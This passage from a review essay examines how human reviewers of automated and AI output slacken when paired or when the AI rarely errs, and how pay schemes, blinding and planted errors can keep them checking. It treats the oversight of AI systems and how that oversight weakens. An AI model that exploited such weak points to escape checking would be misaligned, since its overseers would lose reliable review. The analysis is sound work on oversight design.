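Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, made the same comparison in two further experiments. People who worked with a partner and expected no individual feedback found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one lone person's. Partners who expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures each, so together they found more than one person did.

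A pair can still find more failures than one person working alone, even if each partner finds 25 per cent fewer. If people working alone find 80 per cent of failures, each partner finds 60 per cent, and the two together find 84 per cent if their misses are independent. The pair finds fewer only if people working alone find more than 89 per cent. So either the people working alone found nearly every failure, or partners tended to miss the same ones, or there were too few pairs to reveal a modest advantage. A very high success rate is plausible in this task, because anyone who opens the right two readings can see whether the system is wrong.

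The feedback seems to have worked without any financial reward. Someone who wants a good personal score has a reason to check even if a partner is checking too, just as Ruth would if the company paid her for every real error she found, including those Omar also found. The feedback should therefore work whether people had calculated that their partner would cover for them or simply felt less responsible, so its success doesn't tell us which was happening.

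Feedback is easier to give in a laboratory, where the experimenters know about every failure. A company usually doesn't know which errors both reviewers have missed until something breaks. It could still tell Ruth when she missed an error that Omar found or one that the company had planted.

### Inspecting one after the other

If Omar inspects a change after Ruth, the company has to decide whether to show him her findings. Researchers call the second inspection blinded if he doesn't see them. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarises two experiments from 2022 in which Cymek and Manzey compared blinded and nonblinded inspections. Participants checked the quality of chemicals alongside two other jobs.

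In the blinded experiment, neither the first nor the second inspector did less than people working alone. In the other experiment, second inspectors, who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner, checked much less than people working alone and found fewer defects. They didn't put the effort they saved into a task that only they were responsible for, so they don't seem to have been shifting it to where it would do the most good. Pairs in both experiments still found more defects than one person did.

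Cymek's 2024 experiments removed the competing jobs. Participants searched 320 images that resembled mammograms for the letter E, which appeared 36 times, and had to ignore the letter F. They used the mouse to move a small window that sharpened the part of the blurred image beneath it, so the computer could record how much of each image they had uncovered and how long they took.

Sixty people took part in the blinded version. Those working alone found 40 per cent of the targets, first inspectors found 50 per cent and second inspectors 46 per cent. These differences may be due to chance, but they are in the opposite direction from what loafing would produce. Pairs found 71 per cent, slightly more than the 64 per cent expected from two people working independently, each as well as those working alone. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3 per session compared with 1.6 for people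 working alone.

In the nonblinded version, second inspectors saw their partner's marks and spent significantly less time on the images than first inspectors did. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how many targets they detected, but second inspectors raised fewer false alarms. Pairs again found more targets than people working alone. Second inspectors may have saved some of the time because targets were already marked, so they weren't necessarily less careful.

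According to Cymek, some studies of real mammograms found that adding a second radiologist slightly increased the number of cancers detected, while another found no difference. In one comparison, hiding the first radiologist's findings from the second led to marginally more detections and slightly more false alarms.

Blinded inspectors didn't loaf, but partners in the control room did, even though they couldn't see each other's findings either. The difficulty of the letter search may explain the difference. A first inspector who tries hard still misses half the targets, which leaves plenty for a second inspector to find, whereas opening two readings in the control room settles the matter. This fits the theory of free-riding, but it doesn't explain the blinded inspections of chemicals so well, because participants there could also settle a case by checking the product's parameters. Perhaps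 people feel more responsible when it is their turn to inspect something than when a partner is inspecting it at the same moment. Either way, blinding may reduce loafing more than it would if people thought only about what their partner was likely to catch.

People seem to respond to how well their partner actually performs. In an older study that Cymek describes, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but this didn't happen when the colleague was less reliable. In another study, experimenters told some inspectors of copper parts that their partner was very experienced. But these inspectors could see that the partner had found only 66 per cent of the defects, and they did as well as inspectors who had heard nothing about their partner's experience.

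### A robot as the first inspector

An automated first inspector can build up a longer record of success than most colleagues. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked students to search images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. Some worked alone. Others believed that an industrial robot arm called Panda had already inspected the boards, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. (The arm only went through the motions, and the researchers had chosen the marks in advance.)

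All 72 defects in the first three-quarters of the session had marks, but 5 of the 24 in the last quarter did not. On average, students working with the robot found 3.3 of these five, while students working alone found 4.2.

The two groups uncovered about the same share of each image, took about as long and reported similar effort. Cymek and colleagues suggest that students with the robot kept moving the window across the boards but paid less attention to what it revealed. The joint auditors in the Dutch experiment also became less sceptical without spending less time.

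This is fairly weak evidence. Only 42 students remained in the analysis, and the result is statistically significant by the usual standard only if one ignores the possibility that a robot partner makes people more careful. The two groups also had different experiences before the last quarter: students working alone had spent about an hour finding defects that nobody had marked, while students with the robot hadn't come across any. The students with the robot may have stopped expecting unmarked defects, which could happen even to someone who felt fully responsible for the boards.

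Inuwa-Dutse, Toniolo and colleagues, in *Algorithmic loafing and mitigation strategies in Human-AI teams*, use the term "algorithmic loafing" for cases in which people follow an AI's recommendations mindlessly because they are reluctant to analyse them. The comparison with social loafing is reasonable, but this behaviour is closer to deference than to free-riding on a colleague. The distinction matters when a company adds a second human reviewer. If the first reviewer has stopped checking for errors the AI missed because it has never seemed to miss any, the second may stop for the same reason, even without knowing about the first.

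### Free-riding without money

Most of the people in the Berlin experiments were students, and sessions usually lasted an hour or two. In the 2016 experiment they received €15 or course credits, regardless of how many checks they made. So these experiments don't test whether someone who stands to lose $1,000 would work out the odds as Ruth did.

The laboratory tests do examine something close to free-riding. In the control room, checking took time that people needed for their other tasks, and they knew that a partner's check would count for both of them. They couldn't have been deferring to the partner, because they never saw the partner's findings. Deference to the automated system doesn't explain the difference either, because people working alone had the same system and checked it more. Free-riding is therefore a fair description of what the partners did, although a weaker sense of responsibility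 would have had the same effect. People with a partner were much less likely than people working alone to say that they were solely responsible for the monitoring, but they reported being just as motivated.

Free-riding is much harder to tell from deference when the second inspector sees the first one's findings. Participants in the 2022 experiments checked less, which points to free-riding, but people can free-ride and defer at the same time.

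Much of this evidence also comes from a single research group. Two studies by other researchers found that two-person crews supervising an autopilot detected no more failures than individuals did. These studies recorded how many failures people found but not how hard they looked, so loafing is only one possible explanation.

Higher stakes might make real reviewers more careful than the students. But reviewers also do the job for years, so they have more time to learn how rarely the AI or their colleague is wrong.

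### Two signatures for one dose

Nurses are a better comparison in this respect because they check drugs every day and know that a mistake could kill someone. Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing what the first concluded. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information beforehand, such as the drug and dose, and the second may simply confirm it.

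A 2020 review by Koyama, Maddox and colleagues, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found little evidence that double checks prevent errors. Only three of its 13 studies were of good quality. In one of the weaker studies, a trial of insulin injections, nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers looked for the other nurses' errors in medical records. People tend to under-report their own errors, so double-checking would have appeared to reduce errors even if it had no effect.

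One of the good studies, *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018), used a simulation and found that nurses detected more errors with a double check but still missed many. A wrong dose got past 14 of the 21 pairs who had to double-check, compared with 20 of the 22 who didn't. However, the two groups handled different drugs, and nurses may be more careful with insulin whatever the rules require. In some of the pairs that double-checked, one nurse voiced a concern about the drug and the other offered false reassurance, so an extra checker can do harm without being lazy.

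### Primed checks on a children's ward

*Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) describes a much larger study on real wards. Observers watched 298 nurses at a children's hospital in Sydney give more than 5,100 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, but the nurses did an independent check for 36 and a primed one for 3,296.

When a double check was required, the researchers counted 72 errors per 100 doses if nurses completed it and 71 if they skipped it or left it incomplete. When a double check was optional, they counted 29 errors per 100 doses with one and 37 without. The counts are high partly because they include any departure from the doctor's order, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy.

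These figures don't isolate the effect of double-checking, because nobody assigned the checks at random. Nurses may have skipped required checks when a dose seemed simple, which would make skipping look safer than it is. They may have asked for an optional check because they were unsure about a dose, in which case the check prevented more errors than the figures suggest. But if they asked for one only when the ward was quiet, some of the apparent benefit may have come from the quiet. The researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, but an observer can't record a nurse's unspoken doubts. The study also included only 36 independent checks among the doses that required them, too few to test the procedure the hospital had prescribed.

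Nurses have understandable reasons for preferring primed checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* describes children's wards where nurses did these checks mainly to get the required second signature. They were short of time and colleagues, and some saw no need to recheck a familiar drug for a familiar patient. One said of such a dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That nurse may well have judged the odds correctly, as Ruth did when she stopped reading.

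*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared drug with the original order and look at the first nurse's check only after finishing. This is a form of blinding, but it takes more work than hiding a colleague's verdict on a screen, because the two nurses often stand next to each other and the drug is already in the syringe.

### Independent pairs in a simulation

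Westbrook's team also tested whether nurses find more errors when they actually check independently. In a trial published in 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals took part in two-hour simulations. Each nurse checked some drugs alone and others as half of an independent pair, in random order. The researchers had planted errors, so they knew which ones the nurses missed.

| Nurses | Errors found when checking alone | Errors found by independent pairs |
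|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% |

The experienced nurses clearly benefited from a second check, but the less experienced ones did slightly worse in pairs than alone. That drop may be due to chance, but the pairs' success rate was far below the 93 per cent that two nurses working independently would achieve if each had a 73 per cent success rate.

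Westbrook writes that nurses were 10 per cent less likely to detect planted errors when they worked in pairs. This figure appears to describe each nurse separately, since the pairs as a whole found more errors. It comes from comparing what nurses found alone with what they found as the first of two checkers. The difference was largest among the less experienced nurses, perhaps because they expected a colleague to catch whatever they missed. The less experienced nurses had also done better than the experienced ones when checking alone, so a colleague had less to add.

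Loafing probably explains only part of the pairs' disappointing result. Two nurses who each found 66 per cent of errors would together find 89 per cent if their misses were independent. If each found a tenth fewer, they would still find 84 per cent, but the pairs found only 78. Either the second checkers slackened much more than the first, or nurses tended to miss the same errors. Individual feedback might reduce slackening, but nurses who miss the same errors because they don't recognise them need training or a different kind of check.

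An independent check also added about five minutes to each set of drugs, and nurses told the researchers that it wasn't feasible on a busy ward.

### Taking the second nurse away

Westbrook wants hospitals to end mandatory double checks and let nurses decide when they need one. The article cites a 2024 study by Leah Konwinski and colleagues of an American children's intensive care unit that stopped requiring double checks for high-risk drugs. Over 40 months and 4,417 patients, errors, length of stay and deaths did not increase. This is encouraging, but other improvements during those months could have hidden a small harm, and deaths from drug errors are too rare for a single unit to detect a modest change. Westbrook's own trial is also a reason for caution, because experienced nurses found many more planted errors when they did independent checks. A hospital could still decide that its most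 dangerous drugs justify the five extra minutes.

In *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol*, Fylan, Lawton and colleagues (2026) plan to reduce double-checking in six services at three NHS hospital trusts. The trusts will change their electronic systems so that drugs that used to need a second signature no longer do. Observers will record how nurses give drugs before and after the change, in preparation for a randomised trial.

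A nurse will normally check a drug alone. New and temporary staff can ask a colleague about a step, such as a complex calculation, but the colleague won't repeat the whole check. In the software company, Ruth would review a change alone and ask Omar about the one line she didn't understand. Omar would have less reason to free-ride, because he would know Ruth couldn't answer the question herself.

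## Paying people to check an AI that is seldom wrong

In most of the examples so far, the AI got one change in ten wrong. Suppose the company buys a better model that gets only one in a hundred wrong. Fewer errors now reach Ruth and Omar, but each careful read is ten times less likely to find one. In a 2025 paper, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox: the more reliable the AI is, the more it costs to keep a person checking it. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may delay adopting the AI, use it alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. It may do so even when a person and the better AI together would produce the best results.

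### What the company has to pay

For example, suppose reading a change now takes Ruth only $1 worth of effort and catches any error in it. If the AI errs on 1 change in 100, she reads only if each error that goes live costs her at least $100, because 0.01 × $100 = $1.

If Ruth had plenty of savings, the company could pay her $1 per change and fine her $100 for each error she missed. She would read everything and never pay a fine. But *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) assumes that a reviewer's pay can't fall below zero. The paper treats Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of its own result for linear pay, which rises in a straight line with accuracy. Under linear pay, the company has to promise Ruth $100 for every change and withhold it if the change turns out to be wrong. Since she catches every error, the company always pays the full $100 for $1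 worth of work.

Suppose each error that goes live costs the company $40,000. The table leaves out the price of the AI and the work of correcting the errors Ruth finds.

| The AI errs on | Cost per change if Ruth checks | Cost per change if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 change in 10 | $10 | $4,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $400 |
| 1 in 200 | $200 | $200 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $40 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10,000 | $4 |

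Once the AI errs less than once in 200 changes, the company does better to use it alone. At 1 error in 1,000, Ruth's reading would still prevent $40 of damage for $1 of effort, but the company would have to pay her more than $40 to get her to do it. A company choosing between an AI that errs on 1 change in 10 and one that errs on 1 in 100 would pick the one that errs more often. Only an AI that errs less than once in 4,000 changes would cost the company less than that one, and the company would use it without a reviewer.

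Economists had found related effects earlier. In the model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020), a principal who wants a person to make an effort invests less in the AI's reliability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) shows that better AI can raise finance workers' pay above the amount that would compensate them for their effort, because investments succeed more often even when the worker shirks.

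Evidence from real workplaces gives less support for choosing a worse AI on purpose. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, tested a model of this kind with 181 professional recruiters, who reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that recruiters with the good AI were right 74 per cent of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 85 per cent of the time. If so, the recruiters made the results worse by overruling the AI, and the firm would have gained more from removing them than from keeping them alert. Choosing a worse AI makes sense only if the reviewer catches errors without adding many new ones.

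### A worker who can choose whether to check

Reviewers can often do the job themselves instead. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to an AI and check the output. The gain from a given amount of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. If the error rate falls from 35 to 1 per cent, the gain falls to one thirty-fifth of what it was.

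The worker's behaviour can change abruptly. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. Success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure, so doing the task by hand brings an extra 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units on average. A worker who is too poor at spotting AI errors to bother checking does the task by hand if it takes slightly less than 1.4 units of effort, but hands everything to the AI unchecked if it takes slightly more. The success rate then drops by 10 percentage points. The employer, for whom success is worth 26 units, loses 2.6 units and saves only about 0.4 in labour costs.

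Workers may also misjudge the AI, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) includes this possibility in its model. If the AI erred once in 100 changes but Ruth believed it erred only once in 1,000, she would need $1,000 at stake per error instead of $100.

### Any pay based on accuracy

Yin and colleagues ask whether a cleverer pay rule could avoid the problem. Their argument has four steps:

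1. The AI errs with probability p. A reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e), so the final output is right with probability 1 − p + p × q(e).
2. A little more effort therefore raises accuracy by only p × q′(e) per unit, which shrinks as the AI improves.
3. If pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, its slope must be at least c′(e) ÷ (p × q′(e)), where c′(e) is the marginal cost of effort. Since pay can't be negative even at zero accuracy, expected pay has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p.
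4. A curved rule can be cheaper, because it can rise steeply only where accuracy is already high. But if the same rule is to work at every error rate, its slope at accuracy x must be at least C/(1 − x), where C depends on the effort the company wants. Adding up these slopes gives expected pay of at least C × log(1/p).

Under the bound in step 4, each tenfold improvement in the AI adds the same amount to the required pay instead of multiplying it by ten. That pay still grows without limit, and faster if reviewers dislike risk.

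The theorem also applies to random spot checks of the AI's ordinary output. If the company verifies one change in ten and pays Ruth only for those, it has to pay her $1,000 for each one she gets right, so the average cost per change is still $100. The theorem applies to paying reviewers for agreeing with one another as well. If Omar reads every change, Ruth can agree with him 99 per cent of the time by accepting whatever the AI wrote, so she needs $100 per agreement to make reading worthwhile. If Omar reads nothing, Ruth disagrees with him only when she corrects an error, so no bonus for agreement, however large, would make her read.

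The theorem is less discouraging for a company that can rewrite its pay rule whenever it adopts a new model. Suppose Ruth receives $158 if no error goes live in a batch of 100 changes, and the AI errs on 1 change in 100. If she reads everything, she has $58 left after subtracting $100 for her effort. If she reads nothing, she still has a 37 per cent chance of receiving the bonus because the batch may contain no errors, so she also gets $58 on average. A slightly larger bonus would make her read everything, at a cost to the company of about $1.58 per change, compared with $100 if it rewarded each change separately. The batch costs less because she could lose the same $158 by missing an error in any of the changes.

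But batches have to get longer as the AI improves. If it gets 1 change in 10,000 wrong and the company still pays after every 100 changes, the bonus has to be about $10,000, or $100 per change again. Getting back to $1.58 per change takes batches of 10,000. A reviewer who reads ten changes a day would wait about four years for the bonus, and the company would have to discover every error that went live before then.

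The theorem covers only pay that depends on whether the final output is right, so it doesn't apply to a bonus for each AI error that Ruth finds. At an error rate of 1 in 100, a $100 bonus costs the company an average of $1 per change. At 1 in 10,000, the bonus has to be $10,000, but the average cost is still $1. But Ruth could then read for years without earning anything, and a $10,000 reward might tempt her to arrange for an error. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors, so that a reviewer's chance of finding something no longer depends on how good the AI is.

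### What a second reviewer does to the stake

Yin and colleagues model a single reviewer. With two reviewers, each can rely on the other as well as on the AI, and the two effects multiply. Suppose Omar reads a random 80 per cent of changes and catches 80 per cent of errors. If Ruth's pay depends on the joint result, her reading matters only when the AI has erred and Omar has skipped the change, which happens once in 500 changes. She therefore needs $500 at stake per error to make reading worthwhile. If the company instead pays her for every error she finds, including those Omar also finds, and neither sees the other's findings, $100 per error is still enough.

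| The AI errs on | Stake per error: Ruth alone | Joint result, Omar catches 80% | Own findings, hidden from the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change in 10 | $10 | $50 | $10 |
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $500 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 |

Few companies would raise the stake every time they updated their AI. Suppose this one keeps docking each engineer $1,000 for every error that goes live. Ruth alone would read every change as long as the AI erred at least once in 1,000 changes. With Omar there too, the symmetric equilibrium of the volunteer's dilemma gives these results:

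| The AI errs on | Chance that each one reads a change | Errors that get past both | Errors that go live in 10,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 change in 10 | 99% | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 4% | 2 |
| 1 in 500 | 50% | 25% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0% | 100% | 10 |

The AI in the last row is a hundred times more accurate than the AI in the first, yet a hundred times as many errors reach customers. With the same pay and approval rule, adding a second reviewer can therefore do almost no harm when the AI is poor but a great deal of harm when it is good. The company could prevent this by naming Ruth as the responsible reviewer, but only until the AI became so accurate that she stopped reading too.

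Paying each engineer for their own findings also keeps both of them reading, but in this example it wastes money. Ruth's reading already catches everything, so the company would pay a second dollar per change for Omar to find the same errors. His reading is worth that dollar only if he finds errors that Ruth misses even when she reads carefully.

### Reviewers who want to look diligent

Journals pay academic reviewers little or nothing, so a reviewer's main reward may be looking conscientious to the editor. *Buying the Right to Monitor* models that reward as depending on the reviewer's own report and not on what other reviewers do. In the model, each invited reviewer decides whether to accept, and then whether to read the paper or submit an AI-written report.

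Suppose that people lose 3 units in time and obligations by accepting an invitation, and gain 10 by looking conscientious. They lose between 0 and 10 units by reading the paper, with the losses spread evenly across people. Someone who submits an AI-written report gains part of the 10 units, depending on how convincing the report is.

- If the AI report earns 2 units, nobody accepts an invitation just to send one in. The 70 per cent of people whose reading costs are below 7 accept and read, and the rest decline.
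- If it earns 3 units, the other 30 per cent can break even by accepting and not reading, so everyone accepts but still only 70 per cent read.
- If it earns 8 units, reading is worthwhile only for the 20 per cent of people whose costs are below 2. Everyone else sends in an AI report.

The editor chooses how many reviewers to invite, at a fixed cost per invitation, and averages their reports. Inviting more reviewers reduces the random noise in the average but doesn't change the share who read the submission. If 70 per cent read it, the formulas in the paper imply that the editor needs more than twice as many reports to judge the submission as precisely as when everyone reads it. If 20 per cent read it, the editor needs more than 25 times as many.

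In this model, an extra reviewer never makes the others slack, because they gain nothing from a colleague's work. That may be too optimistic if reviewers care whether the journal makes the right decision, since they could then leave the reading to someone else.

The editor can also pay to detect AI-written reports and discard them. If five of ten reports are empty and the editor detects four, six reports remain and five of them are real. In the model, reviewers don't expect detection when they decide whether to read, so it improves the remaining reports without making anyone work harder. If reviewers did expect it, it could also change their effort.

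When the editor detects more AI-written reports, more of the reports come from people who have read the papers. Authors then gain more by polishing their manuscripts, and they spend more effort competing with one another. *Buying the Right to Monitor* therefore concludes that once AI-written reports are common, the editor should detect more of them and also accept a larger share of papers. The advice to accept more papers depends on the model's condition that reforms must not leave authors worse off. That condition has no obvious counterpart in code review.

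The part of the model about reviewers matters more for Ruth and Omar. If the company judges each of them by their notes on what they checked, Omar's presence gives Ruth no reason to slack. But she may be tempted to slack if an AI can write convincing notes for her, so the notes are good evidence of care only while they are hard to fake.

### Bonuses for not following the AI

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested whether pay can stop people from accepting AI advice too readily. They argue that a rational person will accept an AI's answer even when their own would be more accurate, because thinking takes effort. If a right answer earns 6 cents more than a wrong one and the effort of working it out is equivalent to losing 1 cent, people should accept advice from an AI that is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than they are.

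In the experiment, 180 people sorted up to 30 distorted images into 16 categories. They saw the AI's answer for each image and could accept it or classify the image themselves. The researchers chose ten images on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better.

One group received a fixed reward for every correct answer. A second group received half of that for a correct answer and the other half only if they had solved the image themselves. In the third group, a correct answer also earned half the normal reward, but solving an image correctly earned a bonus worth a full reward if the AI was unsure of its answer. *When Thinking Pays Off* gives these rates of reliance on the AI:

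| Images | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only where the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and AI about equal | 49% | 18% | 32% |
| AI better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| People better | 22% | 15% | 13% |

Both bonuses reduced reliance on the AI by only 7 to 9 percentage points where people were better than the AI, and by much more where the AI was better and people should have followed it. The bonus on every image also encouraged gaming. One participant would "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus" even if the AI was correct. Only the targeted bonus improved the combined performance of people and AI.

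So incentives can change how people use AI advice, but a bonus for independence can easily encourage the wrong kind of effort. The experiment is a poor guide to how people would check an AI that errs once in 100 changes, because people did better than its AI on a third of the images. Each participant also worked without a human colleague, so the experiment doesn't show whether the targeted bonus would still work when reviewers can free-ride on each other.

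The targeted bonus worked better because the AI's confidence indicated where human effort was most useful. An online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* also found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident, and that the best policy was to automate those cases. Radiologists may need a similar division of labour. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which access to an AI didn't improve their average performance, although the AI alone did better than about three-quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight and didn't account for how often it relied on the same information as they did.

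Dividing the work by the AI's confidence could also make it cheaper to motivate Ruth. Suppose the AI makes ten errors in 1,000 changes, and nine of them are among the 100 changes it marks as uncertain. If Ruth reads only those 100, she finds an error in 9 per cent of them and needs about $11 at stake per error instead of $100. The tenth error is among the other 900 changes and goes live unread. The company won't know whether such errors are becoming more common unless somebody sometimes reads those changes too.

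## Secret tests and planted errors

When the AI is almost always right, the company learns very little from Ruth's report that a change contains no errors, because she could have written it without reading the change. *But Who will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2010) illustrates the difficulty with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, is too busy to count the till, so she hires Bob to count it every night and say whether it matches the bills.

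If Ann pays Bob a flat wage, he has no reason to lie, but no reason to count the till either. If she adds a bonus for reporting a mismatch, or for reporting none, he will give whichever report earns the bonus every night without opening the till.

In Rahman's solution, Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob can't know which report will earn his wage unless he counts.

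The story leaves out real theft. If a waiter steals on a night when Ann took nothing, Bob loses his wage by telling the truth. He will still report the mismatch as long as Ann is more likely to be the cause, so she has to take money more often than thieves do. Ann could also cheat Bob by reading his report and then claiming she had done the opposite. Rahman assumes her choice can be verified. She could arrange this by leaving a sealed note with someone else before Bob starts counting.

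### The monitor's contract

In Rahman's formal model, an owner employs a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Suppose working takes $1 worth of effort from Friday, and monitoring takes the same from Robinson. Robinson learns whether Friday worked only if he monitors. Friday won't work if Robinson never monitors. But if Friday always worked, Robinson could report "he worked" without monitoring.

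The owner therefore gives Friday a secret instruction, which is to work 90 per cent of the time and to shirk the other 10 per cent. Robinson earns $1.11 (1/0.9) if he reports work when Friday was told to work, and $10 (1/0.1) if he reports shirking when Friday was told to shirk. He earns nothing if his report doesn't match the instruction.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Effort | What he is left with |
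|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors and reports what he sees | 0.9 × $1.11 + 0.1 × $10 = $2 | $1 | $1 |
| Rests and always reports work | 0.9 × $1.11 = $1 | 0 | $1 |
| Rests and always reports shirking | 0.1 × $10 = $1 | 0 | $1 |

Monitoring pays Robinson exactly as well as resting, and the owner can make it pay better by raising both payments slightly. Robinson doesn't have to monitor every time. If the owner asks him to monitor half the time, Friday is willing to work for $2 whenever Robinson confirms that Friday worked, because his pay then averages $1.

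The owner loses Friday's work one time in ten. Asking him to shirk only one time in a hundred would save most of that work, but Robinson's payment for catching him would rise to $100. Robinson's average pay would still be $2, but the owner would have to be able to pay $100 at once. An owner who can't pay more than $20 at once has to ask Friday to shirk at least 5 per cent of the time.

Rahman notes that the owner could avoid the loss by asking Friday to do something harmless instead, like changing the colour of his socks. Bohren and Kravitz (2013), in *Incentives for Spot Market Labor When Output is Unverifiable*, describe a real test of this kind. In its long technical contract for concert venues, the rock band Van Halen hid a demand for a bowl of M&M's with no brown ones. If the singer found a brown one backstage, he had the whole production checked, because the venue had probably skipped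 the safety requirements too.

The contract can fail if Friday reveals his instruction to Robinson, because Robinson can then collect his pay without checking and Friday can collect his without working. Rahman shows that different payments can remove Friday's reason to reveal the instruction, but they can't stop Robinson from paying him for it.

Alchian and Demsetz wanted the monitor to own the business. Rahman objects that Robinson would then be paying Friday with his own money, so he would never confirm that Friday had worked unless the two expected to deal with each other again. Rahman also addresses the worry that every monitor needs another monitor. The owner can discourage any shortcut that would change Robinson's reports in some situation, and a shortcut that would never change them does no harm, because Friday is as likely to be caught as before.

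### Planting errors in the AI's work

Yin and colleagues use the same idea to get around the problem that a better AI makes a reviewer more expensive to motivate. In their scheme, the company replaces the AI's output with a wrong answer on a random share of items, called sentinel tasks, and pays the reviewer a bonus for correcting the error.

In the last section's example, reading a change took Ruth $1 worth of effort, and she caught any error in it. If the company plants an error in one change in 20, a bonus of $20 for catching it makes reading worthwhile, since 0.05 × $20 = $1. However rarely the AI errs, this costs the company an average of $1 per change, plus the trouble of making the errors.

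Yin and colleagues also let the reviewer choose how carefully to read. In their simplest case, effort e is the probability of catching an error, and it costs the reviewer e²/2. One more unit of effort therefore costs e, and it raises the expected reward by the planting rate times the utility of the bonus. The reviewer stops where the two are equal:

effort = planting rate × utility of the bonus.

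Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility to Ruth, and the company plants an error in one change in 20 and pays her $16 for each one she corrects. Her effort is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, so she catches 80 per cent of the planted errors. If she can't tell them from the AI's own errors, she catches 80 per cent of those too. The company pays her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $16 = $0.64 per change, and neither this amount nor her effort depends on the AI's accuracy.

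When people review work an AI has already done, a planted test item has to be one that the AI got wrong. Crowdsourcing firms, which pay people online for small tasks, often mix in items whose answers they already know, and this works if people start from a blank form. But if an AI has filled in the form and is right 99 per cent of the time, somebody who accepts everything will pass 99 per cent of the tests. Ruth should also have to say what the error is, or she could collect every bonus by objecting to every change.

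The company would like to plant as few errors as possible, since Ruth spends time on them without learning anything useful about the real program. It could plant them half as often and double the bonus, then do the same again, though in practice Ruth's patience limits how far this can go. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues study a related contract in *Clause for Concern*, in which the principal sometimes pays for a second opinion on the work. They prove that when the principal can choose inspections at random, it can keep saving money by inspecting less often and promising more, so there may be no best contract.

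Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data, using simulated reviewers. It cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80 per cent on the survey data and about 70 per cent on the protein data. The simulated reviewers were designed to follow the theory, so these figures are not evidence that real reviewers would follow it.

### When Omar reads the same changes

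Yin and colleagues model only one reviewer. The next table extends their simple case to two, with the same planting rate and $16 bonus, assuming that the reviewers' misses are independent. This extension is an inference from their model, which they do not prove for two reviewers.

| Arrangement | Each reviewer catches | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone | 80% | 80% |
| Both earn the bonus if either finds the planted error | 44% | 69% |
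| Omar reads only what Ruth has passed, and each earns bonuses for their own finds | Ruth 80%, Omar 17% | 83% |
| Both read every change separately, and each earns bonuses for their own finds | 80% | 96% |

Planting errors doesn't prevent free-riding if Ruth and Omar share the bonus. Ruth's effort then matters only when Omar misses the planted error, so she chooses an effort of 0.8 × (1 − e), where e is his effort. If both behave alike, each chooses 0.44, and together they are less likely to catch the error than she was alone.

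In the third arrangement, Omar makes less effort because Ruth has already removed most of the planted errors. The company could restore his effort by planting new ones in the changes she passes. In the last arrangement, his diligence doesn't affect her bonuses, and the pair reaches the 96 per cent given by the simple arithmetic.

This holds only if Ruth and Omar don't share answers. Ruth loses nothing by telling Omar where an error is, so they could each read half of the changes, swap findings, and earn the same bonuses for half the work. The company could prevent this by planting different errors in the two copies of a change. Omar would then gain nothing from Ruth's findings, and he would reveal that they were sharing if he reported an error that existed only in her copy.

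### A second worker as the test

Bohren and Kravitz show how an extra person can raise effort when the firm doesn't know any answers in advance. Their firm pays online workers to check images for an auction website, where 5 per cent of images are obscene. Looking at an image takes $0.02 worth of a worker's time and always reveals the right answer. The firm can refuse to pay workers but can't fine them.

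Someone working alone could approve every image without looking, and the firm would never know. If the firm gives each image to two workers and pays them only when they agree, a worker who approves without looking still agrees with a careful colleague 95 per cent of the time. Not looking therefore loses the worker the wage only 5 per cent of the time, so the wage must be at least $0.02 ÷ 0.05 = $0.40 to make looking worthwhile. With two workers, each image costs the firm at least $0.80.

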